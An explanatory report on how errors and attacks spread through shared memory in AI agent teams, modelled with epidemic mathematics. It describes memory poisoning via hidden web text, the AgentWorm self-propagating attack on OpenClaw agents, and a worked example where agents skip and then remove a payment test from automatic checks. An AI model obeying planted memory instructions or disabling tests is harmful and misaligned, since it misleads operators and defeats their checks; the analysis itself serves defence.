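# How mistaken beliefs and values spread through shared memory in teams of AI agents

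## Shared memory in agent teams, and how a wrong entry travels

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by using tools. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the work finished. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Many organisations now run agents in teams, with several working on the same software or serving the same staff, and these teams usually share a written record.

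In this report, shared memory means any lasting record that more than one agent can read. Each item in it is called an entry, and may be a fact, a lesson, a summary or an instruction. Shared memory lets an agent use what another agent has found out, but it can also spread one agent's mistake, or an attacker's instruction, to agents that had no part in the original event. The entry can keep reaching agents long after the one that wrote it has shut down.

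### Why agents keep written notes

A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic's engineers describe "context rot", in which the model recalls any one token less accurately as the window fills, well before the window is full. They attribute this partly to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which relates every token to every other, so the model has to handle n² pairs for n tokens.

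In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the context window also empties between sessions by default, and the agent loses any state it has built up, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call such designs episodic and note that they are convenient because nothing from earlier sessions can affect the agent. A designer can therefore treat the agent as well behaved if its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current tool calls.

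Long projects do not fit in one context window or one session, so engineers use compaction and note-taking. In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the window's limit and starts again from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to a file outside the window and reads it back later. Either way, later work depends on what the agent happened to write down earlier, so designers have to take past sessions into account.

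### What agents share

Many memory systems are databases that agents search by similarity. A text encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new task arrives, the system encodes it too and ranks the entries by cosine similarity, cos(x, v) = x·v / (|x||v|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Only the top few entries go into the agent's prompt. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits them to five. An entry therefore reaches only agents whose tasks resemble it.

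A simpler form of shared memory is a plain text file, with a name such as MEMORY.md or NOTES.md, that agents add to as they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves notes by default on build commands, debugging insights and project habits. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, all the parallel working copies of a code repository on a machine share one notes directory, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of every session. They load regardless of their similarity to the task, so a line near the top of the file reaches every session.

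Standing instructions sit in separate files, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. People mostly write these files themselves, and teams share them through version control, which keeps a project's files in sync across machines. Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md at launch, but it reads AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use, only if the team imports or links it as CLAUDE.md. It treats these instructions as context and does not enforce them. Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Claude may therefore ignore a bad rule, or the rule that someone adds to correct it.

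Agents also post to common message boards. In MetaGPT, a 2023 framework whose agents play the roles in a software firm, each agent publishes messages to a pool and subscribes to the ones that concern it. Ding and colleagues count this pool as shared memory, although it isn't called that, and note that it has no audit trail and no way to withdraw a post. Lastly, agents hand each other documents. A lead agent may split a job among specialists that work in parallel on a shared file system. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced this arrangement as a product feature. A specialist may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the lead agent acts on a small fraction of what the specialist saw.

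### Why teams share memory at all

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* that agents with separate memories repeat each other's trial and error. If each agent can learn only from its own attempts, each must go through many tasks before its notes become useful, whereas a shared memory divides that work among the team. The researchers work at Kioxia, a memory-chip maker with an obvious interest in that conclusion.

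In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each agent has a private store of lessons and can also draw on a shared one. They tested it with the model GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning and tool use. Agents answered 141 tasks correctly (46.84%) when they could use only their own lessons, and 157 (52.16%) when they could also use the shared store.

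That five-point gain is smaller when measured against agents with no memory. They scored 48.17% in the same experiment, slightly better than agents with only private lessons, and the full system solved only twelve more tasks than they did. All five rival memory systems did worse than no memory with this model. Much seems to depend on how the system picks entries. When Li and colleagues switched off the part that ranks lessons by the results of earlier tasks, accuracy fell back to 48.17%, the same as without memory.

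Hu and colleagues found a gain of similar size. On web-navigation tasks with four models, sharing lessons across users raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over each agent's own memory. Their test favours sharing, because it withheld each agent's own past experience of the website in question, and they report that sharing helps most where an agent has little relevant experience of its own. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a much higher commercial figure, 97% fewer first-pass errors at its customer Rakuten, but doesn't explain how Rakuten measured this or how much of it came from sharing. The research results suggest that sharing brings a more modest benefit when the system selects entries well, and that a memory with carelessly chosen entries can be worse than none.

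### How an entry differs from a message

Suppose five coding agents, A to E, maintain an online shop's software and share a notes file. Agent A changes some code and runs the tests. One of them, the payment test, contacts a payment company's server. It fails because the connection drops, not because anything is wrong with the test. Agent A writes "the payment test is broken, skip it" in the file and finishes its task, and its session ends.

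If A had sent B the same sentence in a live exchange, B could have asked for the error message, and the sentence would have disappeared with the conversation. But the entry stays in the file after the session that wrote it ends, so B has nobody to ask. Restarting A does not help, because the new session will not remember the dropped connection and will read the note as any other agent would.

The entry also reaches agents that A never dealt with. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the links that messages create between agents from those that memory creates. An agent may write an entry in its private store, the system may later promote it to the shared store, and another agent may retrieve it some rounds after that, though the two never exchange a message. An operator who watches only the messages will see no connection between the two agents.

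An entry often arrives without its source. In a plain text file, a line that an agent copied from a web page looks the same as a line that the project's owner typed. Anthropic warns its customers that if an attack gets malicious content into a store, later sessions "read that content as trusted memory". The obvious remedy is to attach a provenance tag to each entry, recording who wrote it, when, and on what evidence.

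### False lessons, planted instructions, changed goals

Agent A's note is a false lesson, a mistaken claim about the world that an agent drew in good faith from something that happened. A reader can check such a claim against the world, in this case by running the test again. But the note contains both a claim, "The payment test is broken," and an instruction, "skip it." An agent in the middle of another job can follow the instruction without considering the claim.

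A planted instruction may contain no claim to check. An attacker hides text in a web page or document, an agent reads it during ordinary work, and a line such as "install this package before running the payment test" ends up in the notes file. Researchers call this memory poisoning. The team needs to know who wrote such an entry and whether that person had any right to direct the team, and rerunning the test will not show either.

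A changed goal is harder to spot than either. It alters what agents try to achieve or how they weigh one aim against another, through an entry such as "a passing build matters more than complete tests". That entry is not false, and a legitimate member of the team may have written it. The change may also be gradual, with no single moment when it began. Ding and colleagues describe how a user's stored preference for fast checkout can build up over many ordinary exchanges until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase, though the user never explicitly gave that permission.

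An entry can also be correct for the agent that wrote it but wrong for another agent that reads it. Hu and colleagues compared agents that shared only procedures with agents that could also look up other users' preferences, labelled as hints from someone else. The preferences were real, and there was no attack. On a benchmark of personal errands such as deliveries and travel, the agents with wider access had lower average success on all four models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

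### From writer to reader and back again

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a stored memory into six phases, from writing to deletion. A loop is enough to follow an entry from agent to agent: one agent writes it, the store consolidates it, and another agent retrieves it, adopts it, acts on it, and writes again. Exposure occurs when a clean agent reads an entry with the mistaken content. Adoption occurs when that content enters the reader's own memory or shapes its actions. An agent that has adopted the content is a carrier, and each passage from a carrier, through a written entry, to a new carrier is a hop.

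When an agent writes to memory, it can turn a single event into a rule, leave out important detail or overstate how certain a claim is. Ding and colleagues warn that a lesson from one failed run can become "a plausible but unproven durable rule", because most systems have no check between storing a lesson and trusting it. Yamanaka and colleagues observe that most memory systems extract what looks useful for the current task and discard the rest. Agent A kept the word "broken" and dropped the connection error, the only detail that would have let a reader recognise a temporary fault. Lin and colleagues cite a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent answered questions in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on it less once the experimenters edited the notes.

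The payment note is easiest to stop before it enters shared memory. Agent A could have run the test again, or recorded "payment test failed once, connection timed out" and left the conclusion to others. An operator can also remove an agent's write access. Anthropic's stores give agents read and write access by default, but the company advises read-only access for any store an agent doesn't need to modify.

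In the next step, consolidation, the memory system merges, summarises or rewrites many entries into fewer. Anthropic sells a scheduled version called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns that no single agent could see, and reorganises the memory, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. Li and colleagues' system follows a fixed rule. It merges a new lesson with an existing one if exactly one stored lesson of the same type (success or failure) passes a similarity threshold. If several pass, it merges the new lesson with the closest one only if that lesson is more similar than the second closest by a set margin, and otherwise stores the new lesson separately.

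Two entries on the same topic can conflict. If the shop's notes file already held the line "the payment test needs a network connection", that line would explain A's failure, but a summariser looking for practical advice might well keep "skip it" from A's note and drop the explanation. Lin and colleagues add that an entry the system distils into a general lesson may gain priority in later searches and seem more authoritative. Ding and colleagues note that the same step often loses the record of sources, because it merges many episodes with known origins into one summary that doesn't list them. But consolidation can also remove an error. A process that compared A's note with the logs of twenty sessions in which the payment test passed would have good reason to delete it. Yamanaka and colleagues argue for this kind of pooling because chance events may make any single experience unrepresentative.

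Agent B starts work the next morning, on refunds. The notes file loads with the session, so B sees the note automatically. A database would have been more selective, but it would have shown the note to agents working on payments, which most need the test. A summary from months ago can also override fresh evidence just because it matches the query better, and Lin and colleagues point out that systems which keep the most frequently read entries may preserve a bad one because agents keep reading it. An expiry date, a filter on what enters the prompt, or quarantine, which holds a suspect entry where other agents cannot retrieve it, can stop a wrong entry from spreading at this stage.

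After reading the note, Agent B could still run the test, which would take a minute and expose the mistake. But B's task is refunds, the note gives it a reason to skip the test, and nothing else in its context window contradicts the note. B skips the test and becomes a carrier of the mistake. In machine learning terms, Yamanaka and colleagues say, a single retrieved item can shift an agent's behaviour as if the learning rate were close to 1. An agent may change course completely after reading one sentence, whereas a statistician who saw the test fail once would only slightly lower their estimate of its reliability.

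The action then produces misleading evidence. B completes the refund change with no failing tests because it did not run the one that might have failed. Some memory systems raise the score of every entry that was in the prompt when a task succeeded. Xiong and colleagues, whose own system uses such a rule, concede that success does not show that each entry helped. In the shop's case, such a rule would raise the note's score because the note kept a problem from being detected.

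Finally B writes its own line in the file: "refund change done, payment test skipped, known to be broken". The file now has two entries by two authors, but both stem from a single dropped connection. Agent C, the second reader, cannot tell these from two independent reports. Software can also count a repeated report as an independent one. The system of Li and colleagues ranks a lesson higher the more agents have contributed it, and an agent that repeats a lesson it read in the store counts as much as one that learned it from its own work. The system records which shared lessons were in the prompt when an agent produced a new one, which could be used to correct the count, but the count doesn't use that record.

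C goes further than B and removes the payment test from the automatic checks that run on every code change. The mistaken belief is now reflected in those checks as well as in the notes file, so deleting A's line from the notes will not restore the test.

The third reader, D, is assigned to upgrade the network library. It runs the payment test by hand despite the notes, and the test passes. D has read the notes but not adopted the belief, so D does not pass it on. But tidying the notes isn't part of D's task, so it leaves both lines for agent E to find. Whether a note like this dies out or spreads through the team depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number.

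## Epidemic models: when a wrong belief spreads and when it dies out

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents to which each carrier passes a mistaken belief early in its spread, when almost no agents hold it yet. If R is above 1, each generation of carriers tends to be larger than the one before, and if it is below 1, the generations shrink until the spread stops. Epidemiologists developed this idea for diseases, and researchers who study AI agents have adopted both the idea and its equations.

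### Two basic models of an epidemic

In the 1920s, people commonly gave two reasons for the end of an epidemic: nobody was left to infect, or the germ had weakened. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end without either. They divided a population of N people into x who could still catch the disease, y who were infected, and z who had recovered or died, and they assumed that one infection gives complete immunity. With a constant infection rate β and a constant removal rate γ (modern letters for their constants), the three groups change as follows:

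dx/dt = −βxy

dy/dt = βxy − γy

dz/dt = γy

In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), new infections depend on the product of x, the number of susceptible people, and y, the number infected, because each one needs an infected person to meet a susceptible one. An infected person stays infected for an average time of 1/γ and infects βx others per unit of time, which makes βx/γ new cases. At the start almost everyone in the population of N is susceptible, so R, the number of new cases each infected person causes, is βN/γ. Each case causes fewer new ones as x falls. Once x drops below γ/β, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the number of infected people declines.

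Kermack and McKendrick also worked out how much of a population an epidemic infects. In terms of R, the share p that eventually catches the disease satisfies −ln(1 − p) = Rp. This share is 58% at R = 1.5 and 94% at R = 3, and it never reaches 100%. Close to the threshold, a slight rise in population density or infectiousness can set off a large epidemic where there was none before. A team of agents could cross the threshold just by growing, because every agent that loads the shop's notes file is one more reader for each line in it.

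The SIR model suits an agent that keeps a correction. If agent B learns that the payment test works and stores that fact, the old note will probably not mislead it again. But a restarted agent that loads the same notes file can adopt the mistaken belief again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that recovery gives agents no permanent immunity, because it changes only the text in their context.

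In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), an agent that drops a mistaken belief can pick it up again. The number of carriers, y, among N agents follows dy/dt = βy(N − y) − γy, and when R is above 1 it settles at y = N(1 − 1/R). With R = 3, two thirds of the agents then hold the belief at any time. Kermack and McKendrick studied reinfection in a 1932 paper and, according to MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, again found a threshold below which no disease can persist in a closed population. An operator could wait for an SIR outbreak to end, but an SIS outbreak ends only if someone brings R below 1.

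### Infection through a reservoir

In both of these models, people infect each other directly. Agents B and C, however, never interacted with agent A and got its mistake from a file. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a disease such as cholera, which spreads when patients shed bacteria into water that others later drink.

Tien and Earn (2010), in *Multiple Transmission Pathways and Disease Dynamics in a Waterborne Pathogen Model*, added a fourth quantity to the SIR model, the concentration W of the pathogen in the water. Infected people shed it at rate α and it decays at rate ξ, so dW/dt = αy − ξW. Healthy people catch the disease from each other or from the water. Without direct infection, and leaving out births and unrelated deaths, their formula reduces to

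R = (α/γ) × (bN/ξ)

where b is the rate at which a given concentration infects each person. The term α/γ is the amount that one patient sheds while ill, and bN/ξ is the number of infections that each unit causes before it decays. Halving the lifetime of the pathogen in the water therefore lowers R by as much as halving the length of the illness.

A reservoir also makes R easy to underestimate. Analysts often infer R from how fast cases grow, and Tien and Earn proved that this method gives too low a figure if it ignores a reservoir that contributes to the spread. When all infection goes through the reservoir, their result simplifies to R = (1 + λT)(1 + λU), where λ is the growth rate, T the average time a person stays infected, and U the average lifetime of the pathogen in the water. Suppose that agents hold a false belief for one day on average, that entries last 20 days, and that the number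 of agents holding it grows by 10% a day. An operator who considered only the agents would calculate R = 1.1 and conclude that a small improvement would stop the spread. With the entries included, R is 1.1 × 3 = 3.3. The growth looks slow only because agents take a long time to come across each entry.

A durable reservoir can also restart an outbreak that seemed to be over. The prion that causes scrapie in sheep, for example, can survive in the environment for at least 16 years, according to *Season of death, pathogen persistence and wildlife behaviour*, a study of anthrax. In the shop, an operator could correct every agent and still see the belief return the next morning if agent A's line remained in the file.

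### R for a shared store

The same reasoning gives R for a store of written entries. Take one carrier in an otherwise clean team. Let w be the number of entries containing the mistaken content that it writes before someone corrects it. Let r be the number of times that clean agents read each of those entries before someone deletes it. The carrier then causes w × r exposures. If a reader adopts the content with probability a at each exposure, the average number of new carriers is

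R = w × r × a

Suppose a carrier writes 10 such entries, clean agents read each one 3 times, and one exposure in ten leads to adoption. Then R = 10 × 3 × 0.1 = 3. One carrier leads to 3, then 9, then 27, until the team runs out of clean agents. If the operator halves the number of times each entry is read, for instance with an earlier expiry date, R falls to 10 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the belief still spreads. If a check before sharing also stops 40% of the bad entries, only 6 reach the store, R falls to 6 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the belief dies out. With the check alone, R would be 6 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.8. Because the factors multiply, two measures together can bring R below 1 even when neither does so alone.

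Even when R is below 1, a mistaken belief can spread to several carriers before it dies out. The expected number of carriers in a chain, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. This gives ten carriers per chain at R = 0.9 and two at R = 0.5. A team in which mistakes often start therefore has good reason to keep lowering R after it falls below 1.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, built a more detailed model of how one false claim spreads through a network of agents. Their agents may reject the claim on reading it, correct themselves after repeating it, or have a correction before they encounter it. R is the number of exposures that a carrier causes, times the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it, times the share of agents without a correction. Checking claims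 in advance reduces the share of agents without a correction, and correcting carriers sooner reduces the number of exposures they cause.

They also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. They planted a false answer in one agent, and the others saw that answer labelled as 0.80 reliable. The first carrier produced an average of 0.667, 1.333 or 1.667 new carriers when it had two, four or five neighbours, which is a third of those exposed in each case. This agrees with a formula that multiplies exposures by a constant chance of adoption, but the design guaranteed a constant chance because the agents always followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and two of the six had private sources below 0.80. Niu and colleagues call the experiment an instruction-following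 test and do not treat it as an estimate of how readily agents believe each other.

The experiment also shows that a claim can quickly run out of agents to spread to in a small team. When all the agents were connected, the first carrier produced an average of 1.667 new carriers, well above 1. But in the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the spread stopped after one step because every agent that could adopt the claim had already done so.

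In small teams, chance also affects whether a claim spreads. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the claim. In one set of runs, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and 19.6% when it was 1.20. Even with R above 1, most introductions failed because the first few carriers happened to convince nobody. An operator who sees several false lessons die out therefore cannot conclude that R is below 1.

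The simple product w × r × a also overcounts adoptions when the same agent is exposed more than once. If the 30 exposures in the example fall on 30 different agents, 3 adopt on average. If they fall on six agents, with five exposures each, each agent adopts with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and about 2.5 adopt on average. The formula also treats the three factors as independent. If agents read the most convincing entries most often, the true R is higher than the product of the averages.

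### How many agents must resist

Suppose a share v of the agents never adopts the mistaken content. Those agents still read the entries, but only a share 1 − v of exposures can produce a carrier, so the reproduction number falls to R(1 − v). It is below 1 when v exceeds the herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R, which is 67% at R = 3. The remaining third are as likely as before to adopt the content when exposed to it, but they encounter too few carriers to keep it spreading.

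Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, trace this result to papers by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975. They also give the version for imperfect vaccines. If protection prevents only a share E of transmissions, the share of the population that needs it rises to (1 − 1/R)/E. When E is smaller than 1 − 1/R, even protecting everyone is not enough to stop the spread.

| R | Share that must resist, full protection | Share to protect if E = 0.8 |
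| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | impossible |

A team can bring R below 1 by making more agents resist a mistaken belief or by having fewer agents read each entry. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, written about COVID-19, defines herd immunity as an R below 1 without any reduction in contacts. If a team has already lowered R from 3 to 1.5 by halving the readership of its entries, it needs only a third of its agents to resist.

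The protection has to prevent transmission as well as harm. Fine and colleagues point out that a vaccine that stopped people from falling ill but left them just as infectious would give no herd immunity. A rule has the same defect if it keeps an agent from skipping the payment test but still lets it copy "payment test is broken" into its own summary.

The formula also assumes that immune individuals are scattered at random and that everyone mixes with everyone. Fine and colleagues describe a population in which each high-risk case infects five high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R is 5 and the formula gives a threshold of 80% immunity, but protecting 80% of the high-risk group alone would be enough. The threshold can also be too low, because unvaccinated people who cluster together have outbreaks even when the overall level of immunity looks safe. Fine and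 colleagues advise health managers to be wary of target thresholds and to aim to vaccinate everyone.

The way researchers count R for reservoir diseases can also mislead. *Variation in microparasite free-living survival and indirect transmission* gives a formula for infection through the environment in which R is the square root of the number of new cases per case. In effect, the formula treats the step into the environment and the step out of it as separate generations. By that convention, the store in the example has an R of √3, or about 1.7. R still crosses 1 at the same point, but a team that put 1.7 into 1 − 1/R would aim for 42% resistance when it needs 67%.

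### The AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) projects the largest outbreak that researchers have projected for a real agent framework. The team built an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents. The attack causes an agent to write an instruction into its own configuration file, and that instruction makes the agent pass the attack on to others. In tests, the attack succeeded 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the language model behind the agent.

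To estimate what this could do at scale, they used an SIS model of 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw installations. In each cycle of interaction, every carrier contacts k = 5 other agents and infects a share s of them, while operators clean up a share g = 5% of carriers. They converted these quantities into continuous rates, β = ln(1 + ks) for infection and γ = −ln(1 − g) for recovery, and took R = β/γ. R is ln(3)/0.0513, or 21, for the most resistant language model and ln(5.2)/0.0513, or 32, for the least resistant. The long-run share of infected agents is 1 − 1/R, or 95% to 97%. Both values of R are far above the 1.3 to 2.1 that researchers observed in an experiment where agents shared files.

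Much of the difference probably comes from the assumption of uniform mixing. An agent that interacts with the same five others in every cycle can convert at most five agents, however long it remains a carrier. An R of 21 or more requires carriers to keep meeting new agents. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many others an OpenClaw agent meets or how often it meets new ones. 40,000 installations with different owners are unlikely to mix uniformly.

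The success rate also varies. The projection uses the rate after repeated attempts on the same target. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% to 62%, which gives an R of 14 to 28 under the same formulas. Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of up to five hops. When agents passed on a link to a fixed web page, 86% of hops succeeded, and when they passed on a packaged add-on, 96% did. The rate was 74% when agents had to repeat the instruction in their own text, because the wording weakened along the way. For example, a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion". A single success rate therefore fits links and packages fairly well, but not an instruction that each agent rewrites.

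The 5% recovery rate is a guess at occasional human oversight. With a 50% rate, the long-run share of infected agents falls to between 37% and 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that frequent cleaning cannot contain the outbreak by itself, but their own formulas do not quite support that. The spread dies out if operators clean more than 1 − 1/(1 + ks) of infected agents per cycle, which is 67% for the most resistant model and 81% for the least. Whether that is feasible depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. Cleaning two thirds of infected agents every month would be much easier than doing so every minute.

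If an attack succeeds about half the time, and each carrier keeps meeting new agents for several cycles before anyone notices, R will be well above 1, and small improvements in resistance will not bring it below 1. Zhang and colleagues tested written safety rules taken from the OpenClaw community, and the strictest set reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. That is a 43% reduction, so E = 0.43 in the formula for imperfect vaccines. Even if every agent had these rules, they would stop the spread only if R were below about 1.8 without them.

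### When one source is not enough

In the models so far, each exposure has its own chance of passing on the belief, as with a cold. But a person may believe a surprising story only after hearing it from several people, and some agents may behave the same way. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe this as a shift in attention from the average to the distribution.

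In a team of ten agents who can all see each other, one believes a false lesson from the start. Each of the others has a threshold, the number of carriers it must see before it adopts the lesson, and these thresholds run from one to nine. All ten agents end up believing the lesson. If the agent with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, nobody would adopt the lesson after seeing a single carrier, so it would never spread beyond the first agent, even though the average threshold would barely change.

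Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if a person needs contact with at least two different carriers before adopting it. They distinguish this from a disease that takes several exposures to catch, because those exposures can all come from the same carrier. If each exposure to the disease succeeds with probability P, the chance of infection after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. In a complex contagion, repeated exposure to a single carrier is never enough. One reason they give is that a story seems less likely to be one person's invention when it comes from different people.

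If every agent needs two sources to adopt a belief, a lone carrier produces no new carriers, so R measured from a single introduction is zero. The belief can still spread once enough agents hold it. Suppose an agent retrieves five entries on a topic, each by a different author, and adopts a false belief if at least two of them contain it. This happens in 0.1% of retrievals when 1% of entries on the topic are false, and in 26% when 20% are false. A twentyfold increase in the share of false entries therefore makes adoption about 270 times as likely. If one false entry were enough, the chance would rise only from 5% to 67%.

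A model of cholera by Joh, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics of Indirectly Transmitted Infectious Diseases with Immunological Threshold*, has a similar feature for a different reason. People must swallow between a thousand and a million bacteria to fall ill, because the immune system clears smaller doses. In part of the range that Joh and colleagues studied, the disease either dies out or becomes permanent, depending on how much of it there is at the start. An outbreak is then possible even when R is below 1. They conclude that cleaning the water may work better than reducing the number of patients. For a shared store, this suggests deleting bad entries before correcting individual agents. The comparison is imperfect because the bacteria can multiply in the water without any patients, whereas an entry multiplies in a store only if consolidation copies it.

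Whether an agent needs one source or several before it adopts a belief probably depends on the content. "The payment test is broken, skip it" takes no effort to believe, and agent B adopted it from one line. A note that contradicted B's own test results might need support from other sources. A team could also require two independent reports before agents act on a surprising lesson. But unless provenance tags show that B's line in the shop's file came from A's, the two lines would satisfy the rule even though B repeated A's claim without checking it.

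### Where agents differ from patients

A virus changes little during the few days it spends in each patient, but an agent or the consolidation step may rewrite a belief at every hop, which changes the chance of adoption along the chain. Suppose R starts at 3 and falls by 30% with each hop because the wording becomes vaguer. It drops to 2.1, 1.5, 1.03 and then 0.72, so the outbreak grows for four generations and then dies out without intervention. Rewriting can also make a belief more persuasive, so R could start below 1 and rise above it. For example, B's "known to be broken" gives a reader less reason to run the payment test than A's "broken" did.

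People also differ in their immune systems, while many agents in a team run the same language model with the same instructions. Wu and colleagues mention that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, and Niu and colleagues list shared training errors among the limits of their own model. As a result, R can vary widely between false lessons. An average adoption rate of 0.1 may mean that every reader has a one in ten chance of believing any given false lesson, or that every reader believes the same one in ten and nobody believes the other nine. With w = 10 and r = 3, the average R is 3 in both cases, but in the second, nine lessons out of ten die out immediately and the tenth has an R of 30. Tests on a handful of false lessons could easily miss the one that spreads.

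Immunity also works differently in agents. A health service needs months to vaccinate a population, but an operator can add a sentence to the instructions of a thousand agents in a minute. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can easily protect nearly all of them, and the open question is how well the protection works. The herd-immunity threshold matters more for systems like OpenClaw, where thousands of owners each decide whether to protect their agents. An edit to a shared prompt can also remove protection from every agent at once. If all the agents share a model and a safety rule, wording that gets past the rule in one agent will probably get past it in most of the others.

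### What the models can establish

Models are most useful for working out what assumptions imply. For example, halving the number of agents that read each entry and stopping 40% of bad writes multiplies R by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, whatever the values of w, r and a. The two measures will therefore contain any belief whose R was below 3.3, as long as the factors are independent and a single source is enough for an agent to adopt the belief. An operator can use this result before knowing much about the agents.

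But a model cannot supply the values of its parameters, and Fine and colleagues warn that models are "just tautologies of their assumptions". A good fit to data does not validate the assumptions either. Kermack and McKendrick compared their curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and the two roughly matched. Yet they pointed out that none of their assumptions strictly held, including the assumption that every susceptible rat on the island was equally likely to catch the disease, and they advised readers not to draw conclusions about the actual rates. Similarly, the number of agents holding a false belief may follow an S-shaped curve for many reasons, including that each agent made the same error independently.

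A test in which one agent sees one bad entry also can't measure R, because it estimates only a. Wu and colleagues stress that this limit applies to their own experiments, which measure how often an agent continues harmful work that another has begun. The other two factors, how many entries a carrier writes and how often other agents load them, depend on how the team works and could be estimated from its logs.

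Even complete logs leave some doubt about which agent infected which. Agent C had read both A's line and B's when it removed the payment test from the automatic checks, so its error could count towards A's total or B's. The average readership, r, also doesn't show how reads are distributed across entries. An r of 3 may mean that agents read every entry three times, or that they read one entry in a hundred 300 times and never open the rest.

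## Network shape, and the price of fewer connections

Two teams can have the same average number of readers per entry and still differ in how easily a mistake spreads. Every agent in one team may read four colleagues, while most agents in the other may read only the lead agent, whose mistakes then reach everyone. A team's topology is the pattern of which agents can read or message which others, and a single number calculated from it is a good predictor of whether a mistake will spread.

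### The largest eigenvalue

Take five agents that exchange notes directly, and draw up a table with a row and a column for each. Put a 1 where two agents read each other's notes and a 0 everywhere else. This table is the contact matrix. Multiplying it by a list of the current carriers gives the number of exposures that each agent receives. If every exposure produced a new carrier, repeating the multiplication would make the total grow by a steady average factor per step, which mathematicians call the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. In practice some exposures fail and some carriers recover, so

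R = (β/γ) × λ₁

where β is the rate at which a carrier passes the belief along one link and γ is the rate at which carriers recover. If everyone reads everyone, λ₁ is N − 1, and the formula is almost the same as the βN/γ of the SIR model.

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) proved in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* that an infection dies out if this product is below 1. The proof covers any network with two-way links and all the standard epidemic models, including SIR and SIS. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the same rule as a threshold on β/γ, which must stay below 1/λ₁.

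| Shape | Links among 5 agents | λ₁ | Mistake dies out if β/γ is below | λ₁ with 100 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 4 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| Star | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 9.95 |
| Complete | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 99 |

The chain and the star have the same number of links, but a mistake spreads more easily in the star. Its central agent exposes four others, and if they all adopt the mistake, they expose the centre four times. Exposures therefore multiply by four every two steps, an average factor of two per step. In the chain, three agents have two neighbours and the two at the ends have one, which keeps the average factor below two. The gap widens as the networks grow, because a chain of 100 agents has almost the same threshold as a chain of five, whereas a star's threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its size.

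An outbreak can stay small even above the threshold. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* analyses a ring, where every member has two neighbours and λ₁ is 2. If recovery brings permanent immunity, the infection can advance only at the two ends of the infected stretch, and at each end it eventually fails to spread to the next member. The expected size of the outbreak therefore stays the same however large the ring is.

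### A shared file as a hub

Agents A to E in the online shop communicate only through their notes file. A diagram of this network is a star with the file at the centre and five links, and its λ₁ is √5. But a hop from one agent to another takes two steps, into the file and out again, so the factor per hop is √5 squared, or 5. That factor counts all five agents as readers, including the one that wrote the note, so the note exposes four others. The shared file therefore exposes as many agents as the complete network in the table, with half as many links.

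A central agent might question what it passes on, while a plain file delivers every entry to every reader. But a check at the file protects the whole team at once. If it blocked every mistaken entry, agents that communicate only through the file could not pass mistakes to each other, however gullible they were.

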